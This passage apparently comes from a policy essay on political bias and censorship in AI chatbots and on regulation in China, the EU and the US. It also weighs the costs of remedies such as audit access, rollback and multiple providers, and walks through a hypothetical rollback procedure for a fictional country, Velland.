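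They then trained Llama-2-13b, an open model from 2023, on more of this material. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Nine people who didn't know the purpose of the study also compared commercial models' answers in Chinese and English, and rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China in 75.3% of pairs. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) gives an example from this research. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT answered that it is not generally considered one, but when asked in Chinese, it answered that this depends on the definition.

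Across 37 countries, models also favoured governments more in the languages of countries with less press freedom. That result is only a correlation, but the training experiment makes a causal link plausible. The researchers found no evidence that any government had set out to influence chatbots. If none did, the bias is harder to correct because there is no order to cancel or official to dismiss.

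Direct control seems to have a larger effect. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked Chinese and foreign models 145 political questions. According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, the Chinese models refused 30–60% of the time and the Western ones 0–3%. The gap shrank on less sensitive questions, so differences in technology or markets can't fully explain it.

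A developer's nationality is a poor predictor of individual answers. Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) found in *Do language models favor their home countries?* that China's DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than three Western models did, but rated France's Emmanuel Macron above Xi. The French model, Mistral, did not favour Macron. Grok rated Ukraine's president highly even though Elon Musk, who runs its developer, had criticised him.

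### Rules in China, the European Union and the United States

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require output to reflect "core socialist values" and forbid content that could undermine state power. Companies must register a service before launching it, and CEIAS counts 611 services and 306 apps registered by November 2025. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers are to prepare at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and check that it refuses at least 95% of them. The model may refuse no more than 5% of the questions it should answer.

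The Chinese government's stated reasons are national security, the public interest and the protection of citizens. A party newspaper article that Cowhig (2026) translated as *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law* also presents legal control as necessary for healthy progress. The main objection is that officials judge challenges to their own decisions. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new SARS-like illness, later named Covid-19.

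China also requires labels on AI-generated content so that people can recognise it. *2026 AI Regulations in China* (China Briefing, 2026) describes tougher enforcement this year, and *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports penalties for the apps Jianying and Jimeng AI.

The EU's AI Act has a similar aim but does not prescribe political views. Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and mark AI-generated content, with the stated aim of preventing deception. But a label doesn't show a reader what an answer left out. The Act also lets the European Commission order a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. This power is meant for serious risks, and it is unclear whether a society losing its ability to correct mistakes would count as one. Mills reports that a July 2026 law postponed the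 rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

In the United States, the Constitution limits what the government can forbid people to say, but courts have not settled how far this protects a chatbot. Officials can still put pressure on AI companies as customers and investigators. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, arguing that ideology makes answers less reliable. The aim is reasonable, but the order leaves officials to decide what counts as neutral.

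The same month, Missouri's attorney general threatened to investigate OpenAI after ChatGPT ranked Trump lowest among recent presidents on antisemitism. He called the answer objectively wrong. The American free-speech group FIRE objects in *Why we shouldn't let the government hit mute on AI speech* that such threats let officials change answers to suit their preferences. A company could give in quietly, and users would never learn why the answer had changed.

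California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes the largest AI developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million. It also protects employees who report dangers. But the law concerns catastrophes, so it probably wouldn't cover a model that hid accurate warnings about a vaccine.

### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it makes possible | Main cost | When it fails |
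|---|---|---|---|
| Several providers | A claim blocked in one place can appear in another | Duplicated work and smaller safety teams | Their models make the same mistakes |
| Outside audit access | Independent measurement of a loss | Staff time, and risks to privacy and security | Nobody has to act on the findings |
| Published rules and change logs | Tracing a loss to a decision | Spammers learn the rules too | Nobody wrote the bias down as a rule |
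| Rollback | A quick end to the loss | Giving up the new version's improvements | The old version had the same fault, or the operator deleted it |
| Switching and portability | Users can leave with their data | Engineering work and privacy risks | The best critics leave and the rest stay |
| Institutions that work without AI | Evidence from outside the system | Salaries every year, even when nothing goes wrong | Their staff share the mistake |

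The Oversight Board wants companies to disclose government requests that affect a model's answers, and to tell users when a law, a company policy or official pressure has influenced a refusal. These disclosures would have exposed a quiet concession to Missouri. But a company might not know about a bias that its model absorbed from state media, and so could not disclose it, which is why the Oversight Board's *An Export We Don't Want* also asks for continuous assessment by independent experts.

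A public register can make warnings easier to find. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents lists the Board's study under the title *AI Chatbots Amplify Government Censorship, Restricting Global Free Expression* (2026). But the entry doesn't require anyone to reply, and its summary is labelled as AI-written. A better register would name the organisation that must answer each warning and give a deadline.

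Audit access and stored old versions are probably the best things to secure first, since they cost little and make most of the other remedies work better. Anyone who rents a model should have a contract that keeps the old version running for at least a year after any change. Each entry in a change log should record what changed, who approved it, which tests were run and how to reverse it.

Portability is worth having, but it can bring old problems to a new platform. When a user moves their list of followed accounts, the list includes any accounts that the old platform's ranking led them to follow.

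Maintaining institutions that can work without AI is the most expensive remedy and the hardest to restore once lost. A drug-safety office that gets 20,000 reports a year could have staff read a random 1,000 without seeing the AI's summaries. If 2% of reports matter and the AI misses a third of those, the staff would find about seven that it had missed. The office would learn that the AI was missing important reports, and its staff would stay able to review reports themselves.

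### The case against many small providers

Splitting one large mediator into many small ones can weaken a society's defences against organised lies. Suppose one large platform misses 5% of coordinated campaigns, while each of ten small platforms, with fewer security staff, misses 20%. If the small platforms' misses are independent, a campaign that tries all ten will get onto at least one about 89% of the time. On average it will reach a fifth of the total audience, four times the average share it would reach on the single platform.

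The same gaps help dissenters who are right. If ten platforms each independently have a 30% chance of blocking a correct but unpopular claim, there is almost no chance that it disappears from all of them. If all ten rent the same moderation model, that chance rises to 30%. The platforms also still have their smaller security teams.

Small communities may also never see each other's evidence. The college's trial could settle the syrup question on one forum while beekeepers on nine others kept feeding their bees syrup.

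When a hospital buys a chatbot from a software firm that rents its model from a developer, each can blame another for a bad result, so their contracts should make one of them answerable for it. Popper made a similar objection to proportional representation. He thought it produced coalitions of small parties in which voters could not tell whom to blame, so no party treated a loss as a judgment on its record. He preferred two large parties, since one that loses outright has reason to examine its ideas. He probably overstated the problem, because many countries with proportional representation do change governments and policies.

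A sensible compromise is for platforms to share evidence about who controls suspicious accounts while each decides for itself which claims to carry. This gives small platforms some of the protection a large one has without giving every platform the same blind spots.

### From alarm to rollback in Velland

Suppose Velland's office confirms its alarm on 3 November. The platform removes 100,000 posts a month there, and its new model has raised the share removed by mistake from 5% to 10%. This adds 5,000 mistakes a month, or about 40,000 since March. But the platform bought the model because it is much better at catching fake shops.

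| Deadline | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Measurement office | Tells the platform's named officer, the communications regulator and the drug-safety office, and publishes a short notice |
| Day 2 | Platform | Stops deleting removed posts and confirms that the old model still runs |
| Day 7 | Platform | Returns health and science posts to the old model, or contests the finding |
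| Day 21 | Independent panel | Decides any dispute and publishes its reasons |
| Day 23 | Platform | Carries out the decision |
| Day 30 | Measurement office | Runs new planted claims and checks that the gap has closed |
| Day 90 | Platform | Finishes rechecking removals since March and restores the mistaken ones |

The platform keeps using the new model for fake shops, so it loses little of what it paid for. The drug-safety office learns about the lost posts on the first day because they may include real reports of side effects, and it can ask doctors for such reports directly.

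A panel of a judge, a statistician and a specialist from another country decides the dispute, because the office that raises the alarm could be wrong or want to look useful. Törnberg warns that appeals can reproduce the original bias unless the people who hear them are independent, so neither the platform nor the government should be able to dismiss the panel's members. The office shows the platform a fifth of the planted claims so that it can argue its case, and never uses those claims again.

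If the panel misses its deadline, the rollback takes effect until the panel decides. False alarms should be rare, and the platform can easily reverse a temporary rollback. Each week of delay leads to about 1,200 more mistaken removals.

If the platform refuses, it pays a daily fine larger than what it saves by refusing. After two more weeks, the regulator asks a court to order the rollback and to give outside reviewers access to the removed health and science posts. Blocking the whole platform would be a mistake, because it would silence every dissenter there to help some of them. If the company has no staff or property in Velland, the regulator can do less, but it can still publish the finding, move official notices elsewhere and help users transfer their data.

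The plan needs different people if Velland's health ministry runs the platform. The regulator may answer to the same government, so the alarm should go to parliament's auditor, and a court should be able to order the rollback. A university abroad should hold copies of the test results and publish them if the ministry suppresses them. Voters could then dismiss the government, as Popper intended. Where they can't, correction may have to wait for a change of rulers, as it did in Soviet genetics. Until then, correction depends on people the operator does not control, such as researchers abroad.
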